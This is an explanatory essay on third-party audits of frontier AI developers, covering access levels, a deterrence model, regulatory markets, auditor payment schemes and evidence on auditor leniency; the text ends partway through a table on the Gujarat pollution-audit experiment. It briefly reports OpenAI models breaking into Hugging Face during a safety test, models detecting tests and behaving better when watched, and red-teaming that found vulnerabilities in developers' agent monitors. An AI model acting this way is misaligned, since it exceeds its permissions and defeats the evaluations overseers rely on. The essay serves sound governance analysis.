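# Competing third-party auditors of AI systems: can they deter harm?

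## What is a third-party AI audit, and how could it deter harm?

In a third-party AI audit, an organisation that is neither the AI developer nor its customer examines the developer's systems, claims or practices against a stated standard. The idea comes from older industries, where outside accountants read a company's private books and publish an opinion that investors can use, and independent laboratories test electrical goods and food. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now face calls for similar audits because their general-purpose models can help people attack computer networks or make weapons, and sometimes do things that nobody asked them to do. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, during a safety test.

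Outside testing of unreleased models has so far been voluntary. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that executives of six large technology companies signed a document at the White House in September 2026, promising, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Whether such work makes developers more careful depends on what the auditors can see and what happens when they find a problem.

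### Audits, evaluations and certificates

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between evaluation, verification and auditing, terms that overlap in everyday use. It defines evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI model, an AI system or the organisation that runs it. Verification means confirming whether one particular claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power used to train a model. An audit, which can draw on both, is a systematic examination of evidence by a qualified party. It ends in some degree of assurance that the company's statements are accurate or that the company meets the relevant standards.

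A tester who finds that a model can write working code for breaking into a server has done an evaluation. The developer may have published a policy of selling models with that ability only with certain filters in place. An auditor would then compare the test result with the policy and confirm that the filters are in place and work, which is a small part of an audit.

Brundage and colleagues use "frontier AI auditing" only for rigorous work with deep access to a company's unpublished information. "Frontier" models are those no more than about a year behind the best. By this definition, they judged that frontier AI auditing did not yet exist at the end of 2025, although they counted one or two recent reviews as early audits at the lowest level of rigour. In most of the public debate, "auditor" means any outside organisation that does audits or evaluations, though those that mainly test models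 are usually called "evaluators".

Certification goes a step further than an audit. A certificate is a recognised body's formal statement, usually based on an audit, that a product or company meets a standard. Buyers can rely on it without reading the audit. Underwriters Laboratories has long certified consumer products this way, and manufacturers pay for the certificate where customers avoid goods that lack it. Certification fits AI systems awkwardly because developers change them all the time, so a certificate can be out of date within days. This is why Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to lapse automatically once the facts behind them change.

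It also matters who does the checking. Most developers test their models in-house. Their staff have the best access, but they work for a company that wants to release the model, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow a test or sign off early. A developer can instead hire an outside firm. CNBC (2026) reported that Anthropic is paying Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, for this work. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) take no fee from developers, and neither does METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR relies mainly on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses their models free of charge. Even these organisations are not fully independent, because they need the developer's permission to see anything that is not already public.

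### What auditors examine, and what they need to see

The simplest thing to examine is the model. With black-box access, an evaluator sends it questions or tasks and studies the results. This requires only an API, the same connection that customers' software uses to reach the model. If the model refuses to help with a cyberattack, however, the evaluator learns little about whether it could. To measure the underlying ability, the evaluator needs a version without the safeguards. White-box access includes the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves, so the evaluator can study its internal activity or retrain it. Gray-box access is somewhere between the two.

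Safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and monitors that watch AI agents at work inside the company, need their own tests. An auditor wants to switch them on and off and to attack them deliberately, which is called red-teaming. METR describes two three-week red-teaming exercises in 2026 on the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents. Both found new vulnerabilities. The auditor also has to know that the safeguards it tests are the ones customers will get. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) pointed out that AISI was unable to properly test the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

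Information security is a separate matter, because a thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without any of its safeguards. A company may defend its public API well but leave its training machines or weight storage exposed. An auditor who looks only at the public product will miss these weaknesses, so the auditor needs access to internal infrastructure and security procedures.

Finally, an auditor can examine the company's decisions by checking who approved a release, on what evidence, and whether they followed the company's own rules. This requires decision records, incident reports and staff interviews. Such access used to be rare, but METR got some of it in 2026. It used employee interviews and about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data to estimate how fast the company's models were improving. It concluded that the pace had roughly doubled in a year, according to Scripps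 News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. This was more an evaluation than an audit, because METR had no standard to judge the pace against, but an auditor of company decisions would need much the same access.

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing conclusions about a whole company from an examination of one part of it. A developer has many models, including internal ones with wider permissions than the public product, so an auditor may give the flagship a clean report while a riskier model runs elsewhere. The developer may also add a new tool or relax a filter after the audit. Components that are safe on their own can also be unsafe in combination, for example when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat becomes part of an agent that chains many small steps together.

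Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much to trust an audit. They call their cost figures loose estimates with very high uncertainty.

| Level | Length and access | What auditors can find | What they would probably miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions of one system, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documentation | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
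| AAL-2, moderate | Months; gray-box access, internal safety documents, staff interviews, some continuous monitoring | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
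| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several separately chosen teams, unannounced inspections, checks on the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of yet | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable within months. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

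For deterrence, the important difference in this table is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, auditors can catch mistakes and sloppiness, but they assume the company is not actively deceiving them. These audits therefore do little to deter a developer that can cut corners and hide it well.

Much testing before release is less thorough than AAL-1. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to five business days to test OpenAI's Astra model but got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

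### The deterrence condition

Deterrence means preventing careless conduct by making its expected cost to the developer exceed its gain. Let *G* be what the developer gains by cutting a corner, for instance the extra revenue from skipping a round of tests and releasing ahead of a rival. Let *p* be the detection rate, the probability that an auditor finds a failure that is there. Let *S* be the consequence, meaning everything that the developer loses if the auditor finds it. Cutting the corner brings in *G* and costs *S* with probability *p*, so on average it is worth *G* − *pS*. A developer that cares only about money will therefore take care when

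*pS* > *G*.

Suppose an early release is worth $50 million to a developer. If the auditor would find the problem one time in five, being caught has to cost the developer more than $250 million to deter the release. That threshold falls to $100 million if the auditor would find the problem half the time.

Deterrence depends on the *p* that the developer expects when it makes the decision. A developer that knows in advance which system the auditor will examine expects a *p* of about zero for its other systems. False alarms also weaken deterrence. If auditors report failures at careful companies with probability *f*, a careful company can still be penalized, and the condition becomes (*p* − *f*)*S* > *G*.

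*p* may often be low for AI. Besides the short testing windows, Axios reported that evaluators often share a single API connection with a usage cap, which rules out large tests. Models increasingly detect tests and may behave better during them. Test results also generalise poorly to real-world use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to learn much beyond the specific settings of a test. He also thought some findings were very meaningful, and cited strong evidence that current models are not gaming their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. So *p* is presumably well above zero for some failures and close to zero for others, but nobody has measured it.

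An audit can also prevent harm without deterring anyone. Brundage and colleagues note that AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems before release, which developers then fixed. If the developer did not know about a problem, there was no decision to deter, and the audit helped by finding what the developer had missed. The condition *pS* > *G* applies to cases where the developer knows, or could easily find out, that it is risking other people's safety.

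### Where the consequence comes from

An AI auditor usually can't fine a company, as a court can, or close it down, as a regulator can, so *S* has to come from other people who learn of the auditor's findings and act on them.

Customers are one source of pressure on developers. A bank or a hospital cannot easily judge how safe a model is, and without outside checks a careless developer can make the same promises as a careful one at lower cost. If buyers insist on a good audit result, developers with a bad one lose sales. Government purchasing could have the same effect on a larger scale. This pressure only works if buyers see the result and have another supplier to go to.

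Insurers could similarly react to a poor audit report by charging more or refusing cover. Some exclude harm from AI altogether because they lack the data to price it, and Brundage and colleagues expect audits to supply that data. Insurers mostly do not use audits this way yet.

Developers may feel a delayed release sooner than any other consequence. A company may postpone a model after a worrying result, or a government may make it wait. According to press reports recounted in Hashim (2026), *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, the White House told OpenAI in June 2026 to hold back the public release of GPT-5.6 because of cybersecurity risks. OpenAI hoped for a general release a couple of weeks after a limited preview. No auditor ordered that delay, but it shows that those who can stop a release sometimes do, and an audit finding could give them grounds to do so.

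Regulators can also attach penalties to the audit itself. Illinois has moved towards this with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. From January 2028, the law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Until then, a developer can generally decline an audit.

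All of these depend largely on publicity, since customers, insurers and officials mostly learn of a finding because someone published it. Publicity works less well if the developer controls the text. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sought such control in talks with evaluators in early October 2026, though Anthropic disputed that this described all of its discussions. Courts may also award damages once somebody has suffered harm.

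Auditors commonly let a company fix a problem before they publish, which is sensible if the aim is to get problems fixed. But if a developer that gets caught only has to do the work it skipped, it loses roughly what it had gained, so *S* is about equal to *G*. With any *p* below 1, *pS* is then smaller than *G*, and the developer still does better on average by skipping the work. For deterrence, getting caught has to leave the developer noticeably worse off than if it had been careful from the start.

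If nobody acts on an audit, *S* is close to zero, so even an auditor who finds every failure (*p* = 1) leaves the developer with almost no expected penalty. Transformer similarly argued that the testing of GPT-5.5 is of limited use if the company has no obligation to listen. Much of the discussion of AI auditing concerns better tests and deeper access, which raise *p* but do little to deter harm unless someone can also impose *S*.

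### The size of the field

The organisations that would do this work are mostly small. In October 2026 CNBC described them as largely nonprofits, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, with a few big professional firms like Accenture. CNBC put the full-time staff of METR, one of the best known, at fewer than 50, while the leading developers employ thousands of people and have raised tens of billions of dollars. Funding has started to grow. METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, and in August 2026 it announced commitments of around $71 million from the previous six months. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds tests for particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round. Finding staff is harder. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that the organisation is short of talent rather than money, and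 Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* noted that it was advertising salaries of up to $503,000.

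## How could competition among auditors make developers safer?

AI auditing is a small field, and evaluators often get only days with a new model. One proposed remedy is to require AI companies to buy audits from competing private firms. The prospect of profit might then attract the engineers and investors that the field lacks. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, developed this idea into a full system of regulation. Gillian Hadfield is a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University. Jack Clark was at OpenAI when they wrote the paper and now works at Anthropic, a company that such a market would oversee.

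### Regulatory markets

In a regulatory market, the government sets required outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, but doesn't prescribe how to achieve them. Private organisations, which Clark and Hadfield call private regulators, apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve the outcome, and the government licenses several in each field. Every company in the field must then hire one of them. The company chooses which one, pays the fee and can switch later.

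The auditor turns the outcome into detailed requirements, monitors the company and penalises violations. The government audits the auditors. It could check a random sample of a bank's transactions for money laundering that the bank's auditor missed, or try to hack drones that an auditor has cleared. If an auditor does badly, the government can restrict, suspend or revoke its licence.

These auditors would have more power than today's because they could collect fines themselves, authorized by both the government and their contract with the company. In theory, the fines would supply the missing *S*, the consequence of getting caught, but a company may soon drop an auditor that fines it.

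*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) applies the scheme to the risk that someone uses a frontier model to make a biological weapon. The government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. A group of experts would decide which companies get a licence, based on whether a company's work justifies high confidence that attackers can't get meaningful help from the model in making certain toxins. The experts would make this standard more specific as they learned more.

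I find this example less reassuring than the one about cars. A government can count crashes and see which auditor's clients have too many. Biological attacks are so rare that the experts would have to judge the auditors' methods instead of their results, which removes much of the appeal of regulating by outcome.

Clark and Hadfield say that companies would compare auditors on cost and efficiency, and that auditors would not compete on how well they achieve the public goal, because the licence already guarantees that. So the government sets the minimum detection rate *p*, and competition makes that rate cheaper to reach. Competition raises *p* only if the government keeps raising the minimum as better methods appear. To encourage this, Clark and Hadfield suggest, for example, holding contests between auditors or giving an auditor that improves on the standard temporary exclusive access to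 part of the market.

### How rivalry could raise the detection rate

Competition would most directly improve the tests. An auditor that finds the same failures in half the time can charge less or take on more clients, so it has a reason to invest in its methods. Clark and Hadfield expect safety researchers to leave AI companies and found auditing start-ups, taking their knowledge with them. They suggest such firms might build software that searches data from self-driving cars for behaviour that tends to precede accidents, or a collection of attacks kept hidden from clients so that a developer can't train its model to resist just those attacks. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor with several clients can also spot patterns across companies and pass on safeguards that work.

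Faster tests would help a lot when evaluators have four days with a model. But a developer may prefer to use them to get a lower fee or release the model earlier, in which case *p* would not change. Hadfield and Clark also argue that government engineers lack the incentives to develop such technology. That seems too strong to me, given what the UK's AISI has already found in unreleased models. Their argument that private investment could make the field much larger is more convincing.

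Competition could also reward auditors for a reputation for strictness. Suppose a hospital chain will pay $30 million extra for a model that has passed a strict audit, but only $5 million extra after a lenient one, because it knows that careless developers pass those too. The strict audit costs $2 million more. A careful developer that is sure to pass earns $23 million more by choosing the strict auditor. A careless developer with a one-in-ten chance of passing would expect $3 million from the strict audit, or $1 million after the extra cost, so it chooses the lenient one and gets $5 million. The hospital chain can then learn something about a developer from its choice of auditor, which makes the lenient certificate worth even less.

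This works only if buyers care about the harm in question and can tell which auditors are strict. Clark and Hadfield expect reputation to help mainly where consumers want safety. A hospital cares whether a model gives wrong diagnoses, but it has much less reason to pay extra for a model that won't help a stranger make a toxin, since the hospital is unlikely to be the victim. Customers will probably create little demand for strict audits of the harms that worry people most about frontier AI.

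Finally, one auditor may find what another missed. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* makes the general point that overlapping audits are more likely to catch risks before they cause harm. If two auditors each independently find a given failure with probability 0.6, both miss it with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so at least one finds it with probability 0.84. If a careless release is worth $50 million to the developer, the consequence needed to deter it falls from about $83 million with one auditor to about $60 million with two. The second auditor adds much less if both use the same standard tests, because they'll tend to miss the same things.

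Regulatory markets don't automatically produce this overlap, because each company needs only one auditor. A rival auditor can test the public product but can't see internal models or safety records. To make switching easier, Clark and Hadfield suggest that an auditor should hand over its tests and results when a client leaves for another auditor. This would also let the new auditor see what the old one had skipped.

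Hadfield and Clark think auditors would watch each other and might expose a competitor that cheats to win business. I'm unsure how strong their motive to do this would be, because a developer is unlikely to hire the firm that has just embarrassed it. The firm that exposes the cheating gains mainly if the government then revokes the cheating auditor's licence and all its clients have to go elsewhere, so this depends on the government being willing to act. A handful of auditors could also agree to leave each other alone, a risk Hadfield and Clark acknowledge.

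### Enough clients, and freedom to switch

The Medical Device Single Audit Program is one of two existing schemes that Clark and Hadfield say resemble a regulatory market. A device maker hires one approved private auditor, and regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept the result. Officials sit in on some audits to check the auditor's work. The number of participating manufacturers grew from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018, when there were 14 auditors. This is good evidence that companies will use such a market, but Clark and Hadfield say it was too early to judge whether the program made devices safer.

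The other scheme covers legal services in England and Wales. Since a reform in 2007, a government-appointed board has approved the bodies that regulate lawyers. Clark and Hadfield found little innovation among the nine regulators that existed when they wrote. The regulators were tied to professional titles, so hardly any lawyers could switch between them. A solicitor who wanted a different regulator would have had to retrain.

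A different problem in frontier AI is that auditors have very few potential clients. Hadfield and Clark warn that two or three developers can't sustain a competitive market, because each auditor needs several clients and must be at risk of losing some of them. Licensing auditors in many countries would give them more potential clients, but it wouldn't increase the number of frontier developers. The scheme also loses one of its advantages at the frontier. Hadfield and Clark say a government could oversee five or ten auditors instead of 1,000 AI companies, but there may be fewer frontier companies than auditors.

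### Bounties and withdrawable payments

Even with enough clients, auditors might not invest in good tests, since a superficial audit is cheaper. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) examines what kind of payment would change this, using evolutionary game theory, which follows how strategies spread when players copy those who are doing better. The journal version (Bova, 2024) has further checks in an appendix.

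The model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. Each auditor first decides whether to be good or poor. A good auditor spends heavily on staff and tools, so it loses 1 before any government payment, but it catches an unsafe company with probability 0.6. A poor auditor breaks even and catches none. The companies see which kind of auditor they face and then race in pairs to bring a new AI system to market. A company that skips safety work is faster but risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. If the auditor catches the company, the company must slow down to half the speed of a careful one.

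In the paper's main example, a careless company develops 1.5 times as fast as a careful one and has a 60% chance of disaster. In the paper's payoff table, a company whose rival is cutting corners scores 30 under a poor auditor if it cuts corners too, and −1 if it is careful, because it then pays for safety and loses the race. Under a good auditor, it scores 39 if it is careful and about 25 if it isn't. The good auditor will often catch the careless rival and hold it back, so the careful company has a real chance of winning. Losing the race is the *S* that deters companies from cutting corners.

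The government wants good auditors but can't tell which ones are good. A flat payment to every auditor doesn't help, because poor auditing remains more profitable. Bova and colleagues compare two alternatives, both worth 1.2. One is a bounty for catching an unsafe company. The other, which they call a "vigilant incentive", is a payment that every auditor gets in advance but must return if the government discovers that the auditor missed an unsafe company. The table gives the auditor's profit in each case.

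| What developers do | Bounty, good auditor | Bounty, poor auditor | Withdrawable payment, good auditor | Withdrawable payment, poor auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only under a good auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The first row matters most because there the auditor's quality decides whether developers are safe. With a bounty, a good auditor spends 1 and deters its clients from unsafe behavior, so it finds no failures and earns nothing. A poor auditor also earns nothing, but without spending anything. A larger bounty doesn't help, because the good auditor still has no failures to collect it on. In the simulations, auditors learned not to spend on quality, and developers stayed unsafe in the cases where society would want them to be careful.

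The withdrawable payment reverses this. A good auditor has safe clients, so it keeps its 1.2 and makes 0.2 after costs. A poor auditor misses its clients cutting corners, and the government takes the money back, leaving it with 0. The payment has to be larger than the extra cost of being a good auditor, which is 1, so Bova and colleagues set it at 1.2. If poor auditors also catch some failures, the payment has to be larger still. By the paper's formula, the minimum would be about 1.33 if poor auditors had a detection rate of 0.5.

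The withdrawable payment fails in the second row, where developers are unsafe whatever the auditor does. Even a good auditor then misses many failures and loses the payment for them. It keeps only 36% of the 1.2 on average, apparently because it has to catch both companies in a race. That leaves it with −0.57, so it would do better as a poor auditor. Developers behave like this when speed is worth so much that *pS* is smaller than *G*. A much larger payment could keep auditors good even then. The table implies that it would have to exceed about 2.8, although Bova reports the switch to good auditors in a simulation with a payment of 2. But those auditors would catch careless developers without deterring them.

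The third row shows a less obvious weakness. When all developers are safe, a poor auditor earns 1.2 for doing nothing, because there are no unsafe developers to miss. Auditors may then become complacent, which lets unsafe developers return. This is why some auditors remain poor in the simulations even with the withdrawable payment.

Bova also found that mixing the two schemes is risky. When bounties made up 20% of the money, the benefits of the withdrawable payment collapsed, though a share of 10% did limited damage. Reputation can also act as a bounty, if auditors win future work by being known for catching failures. This is a problem for the hospital in the earlier example, because the most natural way to judge an auditor's strictness is by the number of failures it has reported, and an auditor that deters its clients will have few to report. Buyers would need another measure, such as whether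 anyone later found failures that the auditor had missed.

### Does the model support competition?

The model is better evidence for a way of paying auditors than for competition between them. Its auditors only copy whoever earns more, and don't bid for clients or cut their prices. Reducing their number from 50 to 10 made no difference in Bova's checks, but Bova expects that a market with few auditors would have even fewer good ones if the model included real competition. Reducing the number of AI companies to 10 did weaken the scheme, which is a concern because there are so few frontier developers.

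Developers in the model also don't choose their auditor. They are assigned one, observe its quality, and behave accordingly. It seems reasonable to assume they can observe quality, since a developer knows how many days the auditor asked for and what it wanted to see. But a careless developer who knew the quality of each auditor and could choose freely would pick a poor one. Clark and Hadfield recognise that auditors may compete by lowering their standards, and rely on government oversight to prevent it.

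Bova and colleagues also compared the market with a government regulator that does all the auditing itself at the same detection rate. The regulator deterred every unsafe company in the cases where society would want safety, which the market did not. They still favour the market, because the regulator also slowed down companies whose risks were too small to justify it, whereas private auditors stopped investing in those cases. If the aim is to deter harm, though, the government regulator did better. Competition could reverse that result only if it gave private auditors a better detection rate than a public body could reach, and the two rates are equal in the model.

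The withdrawable payment rests on two further assumptions. The first is that the government pays it. If a thorough audit of a frontier developer cost $1 million more than a superficial one, the payment would be about $1.2 million per developer, a small sum for a government. The second is that developers and auditors don't collude. The payment would have to come on top of the audit fee, and a developer can raise the fee for an auditor it expects to be lenient. Bova and colleagues warn that such rewards could outweigh anything the government offers, but they leave collusion out of their model.

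The other assumption, that the government finds out about missed failures, is much harder to satisfy. In the model it always does. Suppose that it discovers only a share *q* of them, and call the payment *w*. A good auditor, whose clients are safe, still makes *w* − 1. A poor auditor, whose clients are unsafe, now keeps the payment whenever the government doesn't notice, and makes (1 − *q*)*w* on average. Being good is more profitable only if

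*qw* > 1.

This is the same deterrence condition, applied to the auditor instead of the developer. With a payment of 1.2, the government has to discover more than five in six of the failures that auditors miss, and a government that could do that would have little need for auditors. If it discovers half, the payment has to exceed 2, and if it discovers one in ten, the payment has to exceed 10.

A more practical approach is for the regulator to check audits occasionally and revoke an auditor's licence if its work is bad. A licence could be worth many times what an auditor saves by doing one audit badly, so even a small risk of losing it might be enough to deter bad work. But auditors have to believe that the regulator would revoke it. Clark and Hadfield note that US regulators found it very hard to stop relying on the big credit rating agencies, because so many financial rules referred to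 their ratings. In a market with two or three AI auditors, revoking a licence could leave developers with nobody to audit them.

Bova also tried a penalty for auditors that miss a failure. A high enough penalty eliminated poor auditing except where risks were very low. But honest auditors will also miss failures, at least four times in ten if *p* is 0.6, and they may leave the market if a single miss could ruin them. A fair penalty would have to depend on whether the auditor had done the work properly, and someone would have to check that.

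All of these arrangements require someone other than the auditor to find at least some of the failures it missed. Accidents reveal a few, but for rare and catastrophic harms that is too late. The government can run its own tests, as Bova and colleagues recommend, or let a rival auditor repeat part of the work. I think these repeat audits are the best use of competition between auditors, because a second auditor who is paid to repeat the work doesn't need to win the developer's favour.

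### Voluntary and compulsory audits

Competition may work better when audits are voluntary, because a developer that chooses to buy an audit usually wants to convince somebody, and a strict audit is more convincing. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman describe how insurers and large buyers could create this kind of demand. An insurer that loses money on badly audited developers will want to know which auditors are strict, so a developer looking for a lower premium has a reason to hire a strict one. Andrew Freedman heads Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that would compete for government licences to check AI systems.

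Hadfield and Freedman also mention an Ohio bill under which a court would presume, unless shown otherwise, that a verified developer had taken reasonable care. But if every licensed IVO gives the same legal protection, a developer gains nothing in court by choosing a strict one and might as well choose the easiest. Similarly, when the law requires an audit before a company can sell its product, some clients want only the permission, at the lowest price and with the least trouble.

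Credit ratings went through this change, as Clark and Hadfield recount. Investors originally paid for ratings to learn which bonds were safe. From the 1930s, regulators wrote ratings into the rules for banks and other financial firms, and in the 1970s the agencies began charging bond issuers. By then an issuer needed a rating to sell to those firms, whether or not the rating gave investors useful information.

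A developer planning to cut corners can decline a voluntary audit. Hadfield and Freedman accept that voluntary standards bind only those who opt in, and that only a government can set a minimum for everyone. Competition would reward strict auditors most reliably among developers that already want to prove they are careful. Without a mandate, strict audits would reach other developers only if insurers and large customers refused to deal with any developer that hadn't passed one.

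## Does an auditor report fewer failures when the audited firm pays?

A thorough audit deters nobody unless the auditor reports what it finds. If an auditor withholds half of the failures it finds, the detection rate the developer faces is halved, and the consequence must be twice as large to deter a careless release. Auditors have a reason to keep quiet when the audited firm pays, because that firm decides whether to hire them again.

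### When leniency pays

An auditor that has found a failure can report it and perhaps lose the client, or leave it out and risk exposure later. Let *B* be the future business that the auditor would lose by reporting, *q* the chance that somebody exposes the false report, and *L* the penalty that the auditor then pays. An auditor that cares only about money gains from leniency when

*B* > *qL*.

If leniency brings an auditor business worth 100 and the penalty for exposure is 1,000, leniency is profitable on average only when the chance of exposure is below 10%. At 5%, the expected penalty is 50, so a lenient auditor gains 50 on average. At 20%, the expected penalty is 200, so the auditor loses 100 on average.

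*B* depends on how clients react. If there is an even chance that the client would stay after the auditor reported a failure, *B* falls to 50 and leniency is no longer profitable even at 5%. But a lenient auditor may attract clients who have heard that it is easy to please, and it can save money on testing if everyone knows the result in advance.

The penalty is often the loss of a licence, and with it all the auditor's clients. An auditor with ten clients worth 100 each stands to lose 1,000, as in the example. With only two clients it stands to lose 200, so honesty is more profitable only if the chance of exposure exceeds 50%. With a single client, leniency is more profitable unless exposure is certain, because an honest report would also lose the auditor its whole business. This is a problem for frontier AI, where there are few developers to audit. A large fine could make honesty more profitable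 again, but a small evaluator may be unable to pay it.

Many people who test AI models do it because they worry about the technology, and they would presumably report some failures even if doing so loses them money. But if honest auditors keep losing clients, lenient ones will end up doing most of the audits.

### Choosing, paying and selling other services

"The firm pays" can mean that the company selects the auditor, pays the fee, makes the fee depend on the result, or buys other services from the same auditor. A company that pays a fixed fee but can't choose or dismiss its auditor has no future business to withhold, so *B* is close to zero. An evaluator that takes no fee still has something to lose if the developer decides who tests its next model. A fee that depends on the result is worse than a fixed one, because reporting a failure then puts the auditor's current pay at risk as well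 as its future work.

In *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, Pensamiento and Valdés ran a laboratory experiment to separate the effect of choosing the auditor from the effect of paying the auditor. Some participants played firms and others played auditors. Each auditor saw imperfect evidence about whether a firm was good or bad, then reported it as one or the other. In one version the firm chose the auditor and paid the fee, in another it only paid, and in the third it did neither. The fee was the same in all three.

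According to the online appendix by Pensamiento and Valdés, auditors gave a favourable report 74% of the time when the firm chose and paid them, 60% when it only paid, and 64% when it did neither. In a second run, the rates were 69%, 64% and 62%, differences small enough to be due to chance. The effect was clearer when the evidence pointed to a bad firm. In the second run, auditors still reported such a firm as good 42% of the time if it had chosen and paid them, but only about 20% of the time if it had only paid them or done neither.

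The chosen auditors did not think better of their firms than the other auditors did. They reported favourably on firms they believed were probably bad, and Pensamiento and Valdés attribute this partly to a wish to return a favour. The firms also went audit shopping. The firm with first pick took an auditor 65% of the time if more than 80% of the auditor's past reports were favourable, and 34% to 42% of the time if the auditor's record was stricter.

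Letting the firm pay seems harmless when it has no say in who audits it, but the evidence is thin. The players were about 20 years old on average and played for tokens, and the groups changed every round, so no auditor could build a long relationship with a client. No version of the experiment had the firm choose the auditor while somebody else paid.

Field data give more reason to worry about who pays. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when its customer did. They also reported fewer when someone on the team had audited the same factory before. These are correlations, and factories that pay for their own audits may differ from the rest. A factory that pays may also have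 more influence over who audits it, in which case the data don't contradict the experiment.

False reassurance of this kind can be deadly. Short and colleagues describe a factory in Pakistan that auditors certified in 2012 as meeting a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped behind locked emergency exits.

An auditor that also sells other services to its client risks losing more than the audit fee if it upsets that client. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five biggest US accounting firms, both audited and consulted for the energy company Enron. According to The Globalist's *Enron Engulfs America*, Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, including $27 million for consulting, so losing Enron would have cost Andersen about twice the audit fee. The Los Angeles Times (2002) reported that about a year before the scandal became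 fully public, Andersen's top partners met to discuss whether Enron's fees, which they thought could reach $100 million a year, might look like a threat to the firm's independence. They decided that the amount was no problem "as long as the nature of the services was not an issue".

Enron went bankrupt in 2001. The next year, a jury convicted Andersen of criminal charges connected with the audit, and Andersen gave up its US accounting licences. The Supreme Court later overturned the verdict, but the damage to Andersen's reputation had already ended it as a viable business (The Washington Times, *Arthur Andersen*). The penalty *L* was therefore almost the entire firm, yet the prospect of it didn't make Andersen careful enough. The partners probably thought exposure very unlikely. Those who ran the Enron account may also have had more to lose if Enron left than from a penalty shared by the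 whole firm. One case can't establish that the consulting fees were to blame, and the Congressional Research Service (2002) treated it as an open question whether the fees had compromised the audit.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which restricted the other services auditors could sell to their clients and put auditors under a new oversight body. It did not make companies change auditors regularly, although three former heads of the US securities regulator had argued for this. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, knew of no reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. They tested such a reform in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

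### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat's most polluting types of plant have had to send a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, takes samples of waste water and chimney gases, and files the readings. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw an auditor's certificate for inaccurate reports. But plants chose and paid their auditors, and before the experiment the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the readings were unreliable.

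Prices also suggested that many auditors weren't taking all the measurements they reported. Plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), and plants that disclosed a price had paid about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. The 2012 draft by Duflo and colleagues adds that many of the auditors with the best reputations had scaled back or given up auditing to focus on consulting.

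The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to new rules for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 stayed under the old ones.

| | Ordinary plants | Plants under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool of money raised for the study |
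| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
| Back-checks | None that auditors knew about | 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year |

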